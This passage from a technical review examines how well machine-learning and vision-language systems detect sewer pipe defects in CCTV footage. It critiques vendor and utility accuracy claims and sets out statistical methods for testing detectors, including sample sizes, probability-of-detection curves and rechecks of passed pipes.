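3. In a new image, the software compares the list f for each position with every prototype p, using the cosine similarity f·p / (|f||p|), and assigns the class with the closest match.
4. During training, the software also works in reverse. It builds prototypes from its own answer for the new image and tries to recover the marks in the examples, which penalises answers that do not fit both.

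Working in both directions gave better results than working in one, and adding self-attention improved them further. The thesis describes the results as satisfactory and recommends the method for adding new defect classes quickly. Adapting to a new city is harder because clean pipe walls look different there, as do the defects.

Yildizli and colleagues show how well a network can perform with a modest number of labels when it has already trained on unlabelled sewer images. They compared this network with one that had trained only on everyday photographs, a stronger baseline than the random weights in the capsule experiment. The table gives F2-CIW scores on Sewer-ML.

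| Labelled images | Everyday photographs only | Plus 312,039 unlabelled sewer images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,210 | 28.6% | 41.3% | 12.7 points |
| 4,420 | 38.7% | 44.2% | 5.5 points |
| 8,840 | 43.7% | 48.0% | 4.3 points |
| 17,680 | 48.1% | 51.9% | 3.8 points |
| 35,360 | 50.8% | 54.8% | 4.0 points |

The network trained with the unlabelled sewer images and 2,210 labelled ones did better than the network trained with 4,420 labelled images but without the unlabelled ones. At a minute per image, that saves about 37 hours of labelling. But the unlabelled images came from the same three utilities as the test images, so the gain in a different country could well be smaller. Yildizli and colleagues suggest using their network as a starting point for other utilities and cameras, but leave testing this to future work.

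The labelling estimate also leaves out the search for rare defects. The smallest set includes 65 images for each of the 17 classes. Only 0.4% of Sewer-ML's test images show openings cut in a pipe lining, so someone drawing images at random would have to look through about 16,000 to find 65, and searching ordinary footage would take even longer.

### General vision-language models

A vision-language model is trained on large numbers of images and texts from many fields and can answer written questions about a picture. An engineer can describe the defect classes in the prompt and use the model without training it on sewer images, which researchers call zero-shot use. In principle, this avoids dependence on one city's footage.

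In *Interpretable Sewer Defect Detection with Large Multimodal Models*, Taormina and van der Werf (2024) made an early attempt with GPT-4V. On 200 Sewer-ML images, half of them defective, it scored an F1 of 0.65 for deciding whether there was a defect. A convolutional network trained on over a million Sewer-ML images scored 0.81, partly because it had trained on similar pictures.

The pair then gave 18 models a harder task, choosing between five types of defect and "no defect" on 100 Sewer-ML images. The best, GPT-4.1 mini, had an average F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for guessing, and the best open model reached 0.38. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored between 0.44 and 0.48. Each type of defect had only ten images, so a single answer changes the recall for that type by ten percentage points, and the ranking of the leading models means little. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier,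 so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026.

Many of the models' errors involved pipe materials. The models often reported harmless discolouration in plastic or relined pipes as surface damage, and 515 of their 2,700 answers about defect-free images (19%) reported surface damage. They also reported wrinkles in linings as deformation, and none identified a production error. For most models, stated confidence was high whether the answer was right or wrong.

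With a vision-language model, unlike an ordinary classifier, the engineer can state in the prompt that the pipe is egg-shaped plastic or include the local coding rules. This could correct errors that come from missing context rather than from misreading the image, but the 18-model test did not include such prompts.

Other teams have taken these models into the field. *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal* (2025) proposes them for robots in culverts, where poor visual conditions make defects hard to detect. In *Edge-Optimized Vision-Language Models for Underground Infrastructure Assessment*, the model only writes the summary and a separate network recognises the defects, so the system still depends on the pipes being similar to those the network was trained on.

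### Whether more varied data would close the gap

More training data should help, because a network trained on plastic, clay and brick pipes filmed with several kinds of camera is less likely to encounter unfamiliar conditions. *Self-Supervised Learning for Identifying Defects in Sewer Footage* (2024) reports good results with only 10% of the labelled data and argues for a general sewer model that could transfer to many tasks. The capsule experiment also suggests that some of what a network learns from Danish pipes is useful with a very different camera.

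Larger training sets have also helped when the test images come from the same source as the training images. When Yildizli and colleagues increased the number of unlabelled images from 104,013 to 208,026 and then 312,039, F1 rose from 66.6% to 67.3% and then 68.8%. They also changed the training settings at the second step, which may explain part of the second gain.

A large training set can still lack variety. Haurum and Moeslund's 1.3 million images all came from three Danish utilities, and networks trained on them missed most of what they should have flagged in Carencro, Louisiana. Another million images from the same utilities would probably help less there than a few thousand from Louisiana.

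Adding training images can make results worse if the images are poor or repetitive. In the culvert and sewer thesis, limiting the common classes to 500 training images each gave slightly better results than using them all. *Impact of Data Quality on CNN-Based Sewer Defect Detection* (2025) draws on a Korean collection of about 470,000 images and reports that accuracy fell as the share of low-quality training images rose. The best network classified 92.75% of 400 test images correctly, but those came from the same collection, so the score doesn't show how it would perform elsewhere. Removing bad labels is sensible, but crews will keep recording blurred and obscured images, so networks used in the field will still have to handle them.

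More training pictures alone cannot resolve differences between coding standards. If a crack is severe in plastic but minor in concrete under one standard, and another standard ignores the material, a pooled training set will contain similar pictures with conflicting labels. The network would need the standard and pipe material as inputs, or it would need to learn only the visible features and leave a separate set of local rules to assign the codes.

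More varied data will therefore probably narrow the gap, especially for defects that look different from pipe to pipe. The size of the improvement is hard to predict because these studies changed the number of images or the starting weights, but never the number of cities alone. A clear test would train several networks on equal numbers of images from one, three and ten cities, then run each network unchanged in a city that supplied no training images.

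## Trials by water companies and working engineers

Utilities can get more varied training data by pooling their footage. Seven British water companies did so in the AI and Sewer Defect Analysis project, which United Utilities led with the research company WRc. Together the seven run 72% of the UK's sewers, according to Water Magazine's *New world first for WRc with Ofwat-funded AI sewer assessment tool*. Other utilities have tested finished software, including commercial products, on their own pipes.

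### A British library of defect images

The companies sent WRc footage that inspectors had already coded. WRc's *Ofwat Innovation Challenge* reports that the team cut an image from the video wherever the records showed a defect, then checked each image and its code by hand. They corrected wrong codes in a purpose-built app. Fifteen engineers and consultants worked on this for three months, and colleagues checked their choices. They started with 726,290 images and published 27,262, which cover 72 defect codes and are free for anyone to download.

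Fewer than 4% of the images went into the library, but the rest weren't necessarily unusable. The team wanted 1,000 images per code, which software vendors had called ideal, so it didn't need thousands more of a common crack. It reached that target for only 17 codes. The other 55 have about 10,000 images in total, an average of fewer than 190 each. In an interview with the trade magazine 3R (2024), the German vendor IBAK said that the usual standards contain about 400 code variants and that each needs at least 1,000 training images. A complete set would therefore need 400,000 images or more.

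The engineers selected the library's images for accuracy and clarity. Its corrected labels are an advantage over Sewer-ML, but the corrections cover only what inspectors had logged. If an inspector overlooked a crack, nobody extracted an image for it. WRc may later release the images it left out, so that developers can also train on negative examples. But inspectors had logged something at the point where each image was taken, so most of these images probably show defects rather than sound pipe. They would be more useful for testing a detector on unclear pictures than for measuring false alarms.

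WRc does not report how many codes its engineers changed, which would have been a useful measure of errors in ordinary British inspections. When the library came out, Peter Henley of WRc said studies had shown that survey accuracy "can be as low as 30%". He named no study, and the basis for the figure is unclear. Müller's comparison of German inspections in 2005 gave a similar figure, with both the grade and the defects matching for about three pipes in ten. But that figure measures agreement between whole reports, and two reports can differ on one defect while both are mostly right.

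The old codes may also follow different rules. The current edition of the British coding manual dates from 2013, but many operatives still use earlier editions, according to Water UK's *Certification Requirements for Sewer CCTV Survey Operatives in AMP8* (2026). The companies' file formats were incompatible too, and cleaning the data took longer than planned.

The Ofwat Innovation Fund's *Rethinking wastewater systems* acknowledges that the project did not measure whether the library helped its intended users. The fund, run by the water regulator for England and Wales, paid £189,315 for the work. A few defect types are missing from the library because the team could not find suitable images. The fund considers this a low risk because those defects are rare, but rare defects can still be serious.

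### Using the library as a test

After talking to seven water companies and four software vendors, WRc listed three uses for the library: training, validating and evaluating models. These uses conflict, because once a vendor has trained on the images, a high score on them is weak evidence of its product's quality. United Utilities' supplier had already loaded the library into its model by the time Water Magazine covered the launch. Sewer-ML's test labels are secret, which limits this problem.

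George, Shepherd and colleagues (2025) at the University of Sheffield published the first public benchmark on the library, *A Deep Learning Benchmark Analysis of the Publicly Available WRc Dataset*. They merged the 72 codes into 31 classes, dropped 18 that had too few images, and took 1,000 images from each of the other 13. Three general-purpose networks classified 62% to 67% of the test images correctly, compared with about 8% for guessing. The correct class was among a network's top three answers for 87% to 90% of the images.

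The networks often confused cracks with fractures, sound connections with defective ones, and broken pipe with holes and deformation. Counting mix-ups within each of these groups as correct raised the mid-sized network's accuracy from 64.7% to 73.8%. An engineer might accept confusion between a crack and a fracture, but confusing a sound connection with a defective one could lead to an unnecessary repair or a missed one.

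These scores are modest for an easy test. The test included no images of plain pipe, and the researchers split the images at random into training and test sets. Two classes had fewer than 850 images, so the researchers duplicated some to reach 1,000 before the split, which means identical images could end up in both sets. The networks are several years old and a newer one would probably do better, but the results suggest that British codes are hard to tell apart even in clear images.

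### Prototypes from Exeter and Purdue

South West Water, which serves Devon and Cornwall, has been developing its own system with the University of Exeter. Josh Myrans, who built the 2018 classifiers for sewer images, joined the company to turn his doctoral research into a working tool. The system first detects whether an image shows a fault, then identifies the type of fault, and finally assigns the exact code from the British manual.

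Myrans, Everson and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Coding of Sewer CCTV Faults and Features*, tested the third stage on 30,000 images from South West Water's surveys. The images had 37,841 labels, covering 102 codes in 23 types. The program converts an image to greyscale, summarises the directions of its edges, and passes the summary to sets of decision trees that vote on the code. For this test, the researchers gave the program the correct type of fault, and it chose the right code 74.5% of the time, averaged over the types.

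The difficulty of the task depends on how many codes a type has. The last column below shows what random guessing would score.

| Type | Codes | Images | Right code | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | 2 | 1,264 | 98.6% | 50% |
| Displaced joint | 3 | 1,036 | 91.7% | 33% |
| Fracture | 5 | 10,143 | 80.1% | 20% |
| Crack | 5 | 5,617 | 79.2% | 20% |
| Roots | 3 | 3,280 | 77.2% | 33% |
| Settled deposits | 4 | 1,902 | 66.2% | 25% |
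| Change of pipe material | 15 | 259 | 59.0% | 7% |
| Open joint | 2 | 195 | 51.3% | 50% |

The program identified open joints correctly no more than about half the time. Myrans and colleagues explain that even a surveyor finds these hard to judge without turning the camera. The 59.0% for changes of material is better than it looks, because the program had 15 codes to choose from. Average accuracy is 74.5% if every type counts equally, and about 79% if types are weighted by their number of images.

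On the 18 most common faults, the prototype's first stage detected over 90% and its second classified the type correctly for 70%, according to The Water Network's *Inroads in sewer system efficiency with first-of-its-kind machine learning*. If the three stages made errors independently at these rates, a fault would get the right code 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.745, or 47%, of the time. This estimate is rough because the scores come from different sets of faults, but it gives a better idea of the whole system than the 90% accuracy reported in the University of Exeter's 2022 announcement, *Landmark new technology to improve efficiency of sewer system surveys*, which does not describe the test.

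In 2021, Myrans and colleagues planned to test all three stages together, but no results appear to be public. A later University of Exeter announcement, *Researchers develop AI to help South West Water detect pipeline problems*, describes continuing trials with WRc and the equipment maker iTouch Systems but gives no accuracy figure. It also covers a separate system that looks for signs of blockages in data from about 12,000 level sensors in manholes, but results from that system would not show how well software reads camera footage.

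The Purdue project that the Water Research Foundation published in 2020 was an earlier, narrower prototype with only 50% precision on ordinary video. The researchers also developed "defect cluster analysis", which searches large collections of inspection reports for stretches of pipe where defects lie close together. This could help a utility decide where to look first, but it relies on the inspectors' codes, so it misses any defects they did not record.

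### Engineers judge a detector in Berlin

The Berlin detector tested by Ha and colleagues, a general-purpose network called EfficientDet, scored 5.8% under automatic scoring, but the engineers who checked its output put its recall at 83%. The strict overlap rule explains only part of the difference. When a box had to share only half its area with the expert's box, the automatic score was still 12.6%, because the detector often drew a different number of boxes than the experts did.

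The engineers also graded the 261 objects, out of 1,549, that the detector missed. One was very severe, 11 were severe, 159 were medium or slight and 90 were minor. The 12 worst make up 4.6% of the misses, not the 0.77% given in the paper's abstract. To judge the risk, a utility would need to know how many severe defects the pipes contained, which the researchers do not report. Missing 12 would mean missing half of them if there were 24, but only one in twenty if there were 240.

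The verdict also varied a lot by type.

| Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | 96% | 100% |
| Roots | 72% | 88% |
| Surface damage | 89% | 84% |
| Obstacle | 69% | 80% |
| Fissure | 67% | 69% |
| Break or collapse | 4% | 50% |
| Joint displaced at an angle | 100% | 4% |
| Settled deposits | 0% | 0% |

The test pipes contained only two breaks or collapses. The detector found one and, judging by its precision, raised about 26 false alarms, often at chipped joints or connections. A utility could accept that many false alarms for such a serious defect, but two examples are too few to estimate how many breaks the detector would miss elsewhere.

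These figures are inconsistent. The counts for the separate types add up to 569, not 1,549, and combining them with the recall figures gives about 71% overall instead of 83%. For another type of displaced joint, the researchers report a recall of 96.26% from four examples, which is impossible. The detector's recall, as judged by the engineers, is therefore uncertain by more than ten percentage points. The engineers also ignored detections with a confidence of 10% or less. One of the paper's authors works for the engineering firm that judged the detections.

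The engineers also had trouble agreeing with each other. At first, they labelled different pipes separately, and the labels were so inconsistent that training on them made the network worse. In a second round, they worked as a group and voted on every defect.

The reviewers gave advice that an automatic score could not, asking for a separate confidence threshold for each defect type so that false alarms would not overload the people checking them. They also suggested rules based on experience, such as accepting root detections only near joints and connections. Such rules can remove false alarms without retraining, but they could also hide unusual defects, such as roots growing through a crack in the middle of a pipe.

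### Commercial software against an operator

The most detailed public test of a commercial product comes from Victoria, Australia. *Using artificial intelligence to improve pipe condition assessment* (Bechet, Philoleau and colleagues, 2020) compared software from the Australian company VAPAR with the operator's original coding of 203 pipes. Bechet and Philoleau worked for Veolia, the water company that had filmed the pipes. VAPAR's chief executive is also an author, so the test is not independent.

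The researchers listed every point where the software's results differed from the operator's. Another operator then looked at the video frames and decided which was correct. The researchers divided the pipes into one-metre sections and scored the software and the first operator against the resulting reference list.

| | VAPAR | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.8% | 63.4% |
| Precision | 71.8% | 92.2% |
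| Structural grade correct | 79.8% | 48.5% |
| Service grade correct | 76.3% | 52.2% |

The software found considerably more defects than the operator and raised more false alarms. Many of these were tiny joint displacements that operators would not normally report. The operator was better at finding obstructions and defective connections.

Both recall figures are too high because the reviewer looked only at disagreements, so defects that both the software and the operator missed never reached the reference list. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many they missed. For every 1,000 defective sections on the list, the software found 868 and the operator 634, so both found at least 502. If every section on the list was found by at least one of them, the overlap is exactly 502, and the operator found 58% of the software's 868. If the operator was just as likely to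 find the sections that the software missed, the true total is 634/0.58, or about 1,100. The software's recall would then be about 79% and the operator's 58%. If some defects are hard for both to find, the true figures are lower still.

The comparison of grades also favours the software because VAPAR and the researchers who set the reference grades both used the formula in the Australian standard, while the operators estimated their grades by eye. Some of the operators' errors may therefore come from estimating the grades and not from missing defects. A fairer test would have applied the formula to the operators' own defect codes.

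Most of the footage came from stormwater drains, where the view is clearer and the software did better than in sewers. The exact share is uncertain because the reported lengths, 1,913 metres of drains and 681 metres of sewer, add up to 1,000 metres less than the researchers' stated total.

A later trial in Queensland had less favourable results. Laveti and Pienaar (2025), in *Automated defect inspection for Wastewater Pipes using Artificial Intelligence*, report that VAPAR's software reached about 70% accuracy without human help on 17.9 km of Townsville's sewers. Both work for the city council, which is VAPAR's customer. Their figure combines finding defects, assessing them and recommending repairs, but they do not explain how. The council had uploaded the footage to train the software, so accuracy on new pipes could be lower. Staff still check the output, and the council hopes to reach 90%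 with more training.

### Side-by-side trials that stay private

At least three buyers have tried several products before choosing one or deciding what to do next. Wessex Water, in south-west England, opened its competition with *Bringing AI to sewer scanning* (2019). It gave companies old footage to develop their software on, tested the software on other footage and met seven of the companies, according to its *An update on our CCTV AI Trial*. Kovachev's *AI revolutionises sewer surveys* (2024) describes the outcome. UNITRACC reported the Toronto trial, and Livingston's *Data innovations for the water industry* (2022) covers a trial by Intelligent Water Networks, a group of water corporations in Victoria.

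| | Wessex Water | Toronto | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products tried | four, then three in near-normal use | three | three |
| Footage | archived, then new surveys | five videos, then 5.6 km for one product | at least 2 km from each of ten corporations |
| Products named | only the winner, Molfar | none | Blackbook.ai/AWS, VAPAR, INLOC Robotics |
| Public result | Molfar won the contract | two failed the engineers' criteria, one passed | "promising", report for members only |

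None of the three published an accuracy figure for each product. In Victoria, the vendors also worked with different numbers of corporations, so they did not all process the same footage. The group concluded that it needed more work to establish how accurate the products were.

The article on Toronto's trial gives the most detail about errors. The winning software reported 258 minor cracks in 5.6 km of sewer where experienced operators had logged 88. It coded about as many severe defects as the operators did, and exactly as many connections. The engineers considered its codes for severe defects generally more appropriate than the operators'. However, similar totals do not show that the software and the operators found the same defects, and the article does not report how many of the 170 extra cracks were real. After comparing the software's codes with the operators' for three months, the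 engineers began to rely on the software.

There appears to be no public, independent comparison in English that gives accuracy figures for named coding products, though there may be some in German or Japanese. Results from Japan would be hard to apply elsewhere because the Japanese coding system has only ten defect types, according to Co-UDlabs, a European research project on urban drainage. A utility choosing between products therefore has to run its own trial or ask another utility for results in confidence.

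### What the published percentages count

Vendors and their customers publish figures, but many of these do not measure accuracy. *Tuning Into a 99% Increase in Productivity for CCTV Inspection*, a brochure from the American vendor SewerAI, reports a large gain in productivity. Another SewerAI brochure gives a score for finding cross-bores, which are pipes or cables accidentally drilled through a sewer. The engineering company AECOM also gives a figure for its product PipeInsights.

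| Product | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| SewerAI AutoCode | 99% increase | feet of pipe filmed per crew and shift |
| SewerAI AutoCode | 97.5% | 39 of 40 cross-bores found before human review |
| AECOM PipeInsights | 95% | share of the most common defects it is trained to recognise |
| Molfar, at Wessex Water | more than doubled | metres of sewer surveyed per crew and day |

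AECOM's 95% describes the range of defects the software covers. The software could be trained on a type of defect and still miss most examples of it. The cross-bore figure is a recall, but it comes from only 40 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%. SewerAI's 100% is the accuracy after people had reviewed the output, so it measures the software and the reviewers together.

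SewerAI's reported 99% increase in crew output comes from a comparison of two cleaning and inspection projects in northern California. In 2019, a crew filmed and coded an average of 1,353 feet per shift. In 2020, when the software did the coding, it filmed 2,691 feet. The company left out half days, equipment breakdowns and time spent removing obstructions. The figure also excludes the hours certified reviewers spent deleting false alarms and adding details such as clock positions. The gain for the utility as a whole is therefore smaller than 99%, though it could still be large.

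Wessex Water's gain comes from the same change in how crews work. Its crews drive the camera straight through the sewer without stopping to log defects, and Molfar's software produces the list afterwards. By February 2024, the company had surveyed over 100 km this way and was covering more sewer for the same money. Kovachev gives no accuracy figures. Because nobody logs defects during the survey, a defect the software misses will usually be found only if someone rechecks the footage or the pipe fails. But a utility that inspects twice as much pipe can find more defects in total even if its recall is somewhat lower.

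Driving the camera faster can also blur the picture. Macey and Perkins (2024), in *Human or Machine, the Importance of Image Clarity*, put the limit for accurate human coding at about 30 feet a minute. They report that a working group of NASSCO, the association behind PACP, was testing software on footage filmed at 30, 45 and 60 feet a minute. They warn that without verification, the extra speed "will be of very little value", even though Macey works for AECOM, which sells such software.

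Buyers cannot rely on certification either. Under British water companies' guidance, inspectors should hold a certificate in the current coding manual and renew it every five years, but the guidance does not cover software. In North America, NASSCO's *Artificial intelligence for sewer systems from a PACP perspective* (2023) reports that the association had not certified any AI system for recognising every PACP observation and had not yet defined a way to rate products. NASSCO adds that some users may not need every code, which is reasonable for a utility that only wants to find roots.

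Vendors also cite checks by their customers and others. In a brochure, SewerAI (2026) reports more than 125 accuracy audits by third parties, but that number doesn't show how many defects the software missed. According to the brochure, a certified technician corrects the software's output and a senior reviewer checks it again, so an audit of the finished reports would measure the software and both human checks together.

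## How to test a detector before relying on it

Vendors' percentages often measure something other than accuracy, so a utility that wants to know what a detector will miss in its own pipes has to test it there. The studies so far suggest eight steps. The order of the steps matters, because people who choose the pass mark after seeing the results can easily set it so that their preferred product passes.

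1. Define the decision that the output will inform, and what a miss would cost. In The Hague, a class 3 crack led to no action and a class 4 crack to a new pipe, so a test there would need many cracks near that boundary.
2. Draw whole inspections at random from the ordinary work list, at natural prevalence. Keep the blurred, flooded and abandoned ones.
3. Keep the test pipes out of training, along with at least one whole district and one type of camera. Leave-two-inspections-out validation separates inspections but not cities or cameras.
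4. Have several inspectors label the footage without seeing each other's codes or the software's, then let an expert settle the differences.
5. Fix the required recall, find the threshold that reaches it on separate footage, and freeze the software and the threshold before the test.
6. Report recall and false alarms by defect type, severity, pipe material and visibility. Count the stretches that the detector marked "not inspectable".
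7. Run the detector beside normal practice for some months, with its output hidden from the inspectors.
8. Once people act on the output, keep rechecking a random sample of the pipes that the detector passed.

The cost of a miss determines how many false alarms are worth checking. Suppose checking an alarm costs 2 euros and missing a defect costs 1,000 (both figures are invented). The utility should keep lowering the threshold as long as at least one in 500 of the extra alarms is real. In the Dutch re-test, going from 90% to 99% recall meant reviewing about 650 more images for each additional defective one, so at these prices that step would cost more than it saved. A collapse under a road costs far more, and a utility may reasonably set a minimum recall for severe defects however many alarms it has to check.

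Much of this is ordinary advice for testing machine learning. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes setting aside 10 to 30% of the data for testing, with a separate portion for outside testers. It tells government test teams to find out which measure the developers optimised in training, because the wrong measure "can be more harmful than using no metric at all". For example, tuning a network for the best overall F1 may make it identify more displaced joints correctly but miss rare breaks.

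The Department of Defense also advises checking that training and test data are statistically similar. For a sewer detector, this check suits the random sample of inspections, which measures performance in familiar conditions. Data from the district and camera kept out of training must differ from the training data to measure the effect of distribution shift.

A utility usually can't examine the neural network inside a commercial product, but it can film some pipes twice and compare the two lists of defects. This checks whether small changes in the input cause large changes in the output, a known weakness of machine learning.

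### How many defects a test needs

If a detector's true recall were only 95%, its chance of finding n independent defects without a miss would be 0.95 to the power n. The tester wants this chance to be 5% or less, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

If a detector finds all 59 defects in a test, its recall is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, it would have to find 29 out of 29 to show at least 90% recall, and 299 out of 299 to show at least 99%.

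Smaller trials support much weaker claims. If software finds all 20 severe defects in a trial, its recall could still be as low as 86%. Toronto's engineers required software to find every severe defect. That is a sensible pass mark, but software that meets it in a few kilometres of pipe may still miss severe defects elsewhere.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good detectors. A detector with a true recall of 98% has only a 30% chance of finding all 59 defects. A larger test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim of 95% recall.

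| Misses allowed | Defects needed | Chance that a detector with 98% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The utility has to choose the number of defects before the test. Otherwise it could start with 59 defects, see one miss, and keep adding footage until the detector passes.

Finding enough defects takes the most work. Porous pipe appears in 187 of the 2,202,582 Dutch images, or about one in 11,800, so collecting 59 examples would take about 695,000 images. The table gives the same calculation for other defects, assuming one image every 5 cm of pipe.

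| Defect | Dutch images showing it | Images needed for 59 examples | Length of sewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced joint | 4,988 | 26,000 | 1.3 km |
| Fissure | 1,442 | 90,000 | 4.5 km |
| Roots | 629 | 207,000 | 10 km |
| Settled deposits | 219 | 593,000 | 30 km |
| Porous pipe | 187 | 695,000 | 35 km |

These are averages, so about half of all samples of that size would contain fewer than 59 examples. For a 95% chance of getting at least 59 images of porous pipe, the tester would need about 850,000 images, even if the defects were scattered at random.

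In fact they cluster, which raises the number further. Ten pictures of the same porous wall are not ten independent tests, because a detector that misses the first will probably miss the others. If each affected pipe supplies m images, and the detector's results on them have a correlation of ρ, the number of images needed grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten images per pipe and a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs about 325 images instead of 59. Counting each affected pipe only once is safer. The 219 Dutch images of settled deposits come from 164 pipes, so counting pipes raises the footage needed from 593,000 images to about 792,000. Even that may be too few, since neighbouring pipes are often alike.

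### Recall by defect size

Recall also depends on the size of the defects in the test. Engineers who look for flaws in aircraft parts or welds without damaging them, a field called non-destructive testing, therefore plot the probability of detection (POD) against the size of the flaw. They inspect many flaws of known size, record each as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve to the results. A common choice is

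ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = α + β ln a

where a is the size of the flaw, and α and β are the values that fit the results best. A higher β means a sharper change from flaws that the method usually misses to flaws that it usually finds.

The formula simplifies to POD = a² / (1 + a²) for a hypothetical crack detector with α = 0 and β = 2, where a is the crack width in millimetres.

| Crack width | Probability of detection |
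|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 20% |
| 1 mm | 50% |
| 2 mm | 80% |
| 3 mm | 90% |
| 5 mm | 96% |

The same software would score 96% on a test set of 5 mm cracks but 65% on a set split evenly between 1 mm and 2 mm cracks. Selecting images of larger cracks is one way to raise a score.

Engineers often quote the size at which the curve reaches 90%, here 3 mm. To allow for the limited number of flaws in the test, a stricter version uses the size at which the curve's lower 95% confidence limit reaches 90%, which is always larger. A utility can compare this size with the smallest crack that would change a repair decision. If a 2 mm crack would change the decision, this detector is not good enough, even if its average recall is high.

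Ordinary CCTV footage does not give a crack's true width, so a utility could measure cracks by hand in sewers large enough to enter, or film test pipes with cracks of known width. Severity levels are a cheaper but less precise substitute for measured widths. Testers also have to report false alarms at the threshold used to measure probability of detection (POD), since a program that flags every image has a POD of 100% for cracks of any size.

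### Measuring inspectors the same way

The test should also measure how many of the same defects human inspectors find, because a recall of 80% is poor if they find 95% and good if they find 60%. Klerk, Kanning and colleagues (2021) measured this for dike inspectors in *Accuracy of visual inspection of flood defences*. They mapped the damage on four stretches of dike along the river Waal in the Netherlands. In March 2020, 22 inspectors then checked the stretches, alone or in pairs, for a total of 14 rounds on each stretch. The study's probability of detection is the share of existing damage that inspectors registered, which is the same as recall.

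Recall ranged from 0 to almost 90% for individual spots of damage, and from about 25% to 55–60% for individual inspectors. Inspectors recorded the worst class of damage with the correct severity 18% of the time, rated it as milder 22% of the time, and missed it 60% of the time.

Inspectors left out some of the missing 60% deliberately. They skip damage they consider harmless, and some logged only one or two animal burrows because a crew would repair the whole stretch anyway. On one stretch, 86% of inspection rounds registered at least one burrow, although recall for single burrows was often much lower. A sewer test can avoid this problem by scoring in the units the utility uses for repairs. If the utility replaces whole pipes, finding one of three breaks in a pipe may be enough, but if it patches breaks one by one, the detector has to find all three.

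The dike test also shows how hard it is to establish the correct answers. On a stretch covered with basalt blocks, the researchers' survey before the test found only one of the four loose blocks. They recorded the other three after the test. High water made the blocks harder to inspect during the test.

On the same stretch, six of seven pairs noticed signs that blocks no longer held each other in place, compared with one of seven inspectors working alone. This suggests that a second inspector can help a lot with damage that is hard to see. But absences determined who worked alone, and there were only seven rounds of each kind.

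The figures support reporting results by type of defect, although their values do not apply to sewers. An American study of bridge inspections that Klerk and colleagues cite also supports this. Its detection rates ranged from about 4% for some weld cracks to 100% for damaged paint.

### Testing with worse pictures

A test can also include poor visibility. In *Evaluierung von KI-Methoden zur Schadensdetektion an Ingenieurbauwerken im Kontext von Bildqualität* (2023), Rodehorst, Debus and colleagues describe a method for concrete structures that they developed in ev.AI.luate, a German, Austrian and Swiss project. Engineers marked cracks, rust, broken-off concrete and other damage in 466 images. Software then made 15 copies of each image with different sharpness or contrast. These changes do not move anything in the picture, so the original marks remain correct and nobody has to label the copies.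 With 18 further images of cracks at various widths and angles, the set has 7,474 images.

The researchers tried the method on a detector they had trained on images of bridges. They scored it by how closely the areas it marked as damaged overlapped with those marked by engineers. Blur lowered the overlap for cracks but had little effect on other damage, probably because the training had included blurred images. As contrast fell, the overlap for rust and broken-off concrete rose. The researchers suggest that this is because both cover larger areas than cracks, and because rust is recognisable by its colour.

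The detector kept 97.6% of its original overlap when image quality changed, but it found only about a third of the places where concrete had broken off and raised many false alarms for rust. A detector can seem robust to poor images because it already misses many defects in good ones. A utility should therefore check recall at each level of image quality as well as the change in score.

Overlap can also mislead. This detector followed cracks accurately but drew them too wide, which kept its overlap for cracks at around 40 to 50%. In seven images of a growing crack, it detected the crack from the first image, but its overlap was highest in the sixth, when the crack had become wide enough to match the drawing. The low score matters to someone who needs to know a crack's width, but it could lead someone who only needs to know whether a crack is there to reject a useful detector.

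According to *ev.AI.luate*, a project summary from D-A-CH Kooperation Verkehrsinfrastrukturforschung, the partners wrote their evaluation software so that building authorities and infrastructure operators can assess detectors themselves. A sewer utility could use the same approach to find the level of blur or darkness at which recall drops below its requirement. If footage is blurrier or darker than that, the software should report "not inspectable". Artificial blur only roughly imitates mist or grease on a lens, though, and defects under water still need a separate test in drained pipes.

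### Running unseen, and checking what the detector passes

A detector that does well on archived footage should next process new inspections while inspectors work as usual. The inspectors must not see its output, or their codes would no longer be an independent check. Several months of testing should cover wet and dry weather and would reveal practical problems, such as files the software cannot read. Reviewers then settle disagreements between the detector and the inspectors, and recheck a random sample of the footage in which neither found a defect. The VAPAR test in Victoria left out this recheck.

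The same kind of sampling has to continue once the utility relies on the detector, and a small sample can miss many severe defects. Suppose the software screens 10,000 pipes in a year and flags 4,000, of which 300 have a severe defect. An inspector rechecks 300 of the 6,000 passed pipes (5%) and finds no severe defects. If D of the passed pipes had a severe defect, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be about 0.95 to the power D, which stays above 5% until D reaches 59. Up to 58 severe cases could therefore remain, and recall could be as low as 300/358, or 84%. To support a claim of 95% recall, the inspector would have to recheck about 1,025 of the passed pipes and find no severe defects.

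The utility can learn more from each check by sampling more heavily where it expects trouble, such as among old concrete pipes or pipes with scores just below the threshold. It then has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For some checks, it should also clean the pipe and film it again.

New versions of the software need testing too, because an update that improves average performance can make the detector worse at one type of defect. WRc's approval requirements for a survey-reporting program include a record of all software revisions. A utility can ask a detector's vendor for the same record and rerun the test on its hidden footage after each change.

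### Three uses and the evidence for each

How much evidence a utility needs depends on what happens to a defect that the detector misses.

| Use | After a miss | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting footage, with people viewing only what the software flags | Nobody sees the defect | Recall with a confidence limit for each serious defect, footage saved, regular checks of passed footage |
| Second reader, after an inspector has coded the pipe | The inspector may have logged it already | Real defects added per hour of checking, and evidence that inspectors stay as careful as before |
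| Unattended coding | The report and the condition grade leave it out | Everything needed for sorting, plus correct codes, severities and positions, and the share of pipes where the repair decision would change |

A detector is easiest to justify as a second reader, but its recall alone does not show how much it would help. The utility has to count the defects it finds that inspectors missed. Suppose an inspector finds 75 of 100 defects. A detector that finds 20 of the other 25 raises the total to 95. One that has learned to miss the same kinds of defects as inspectors may find only five of them, for a total of 80.

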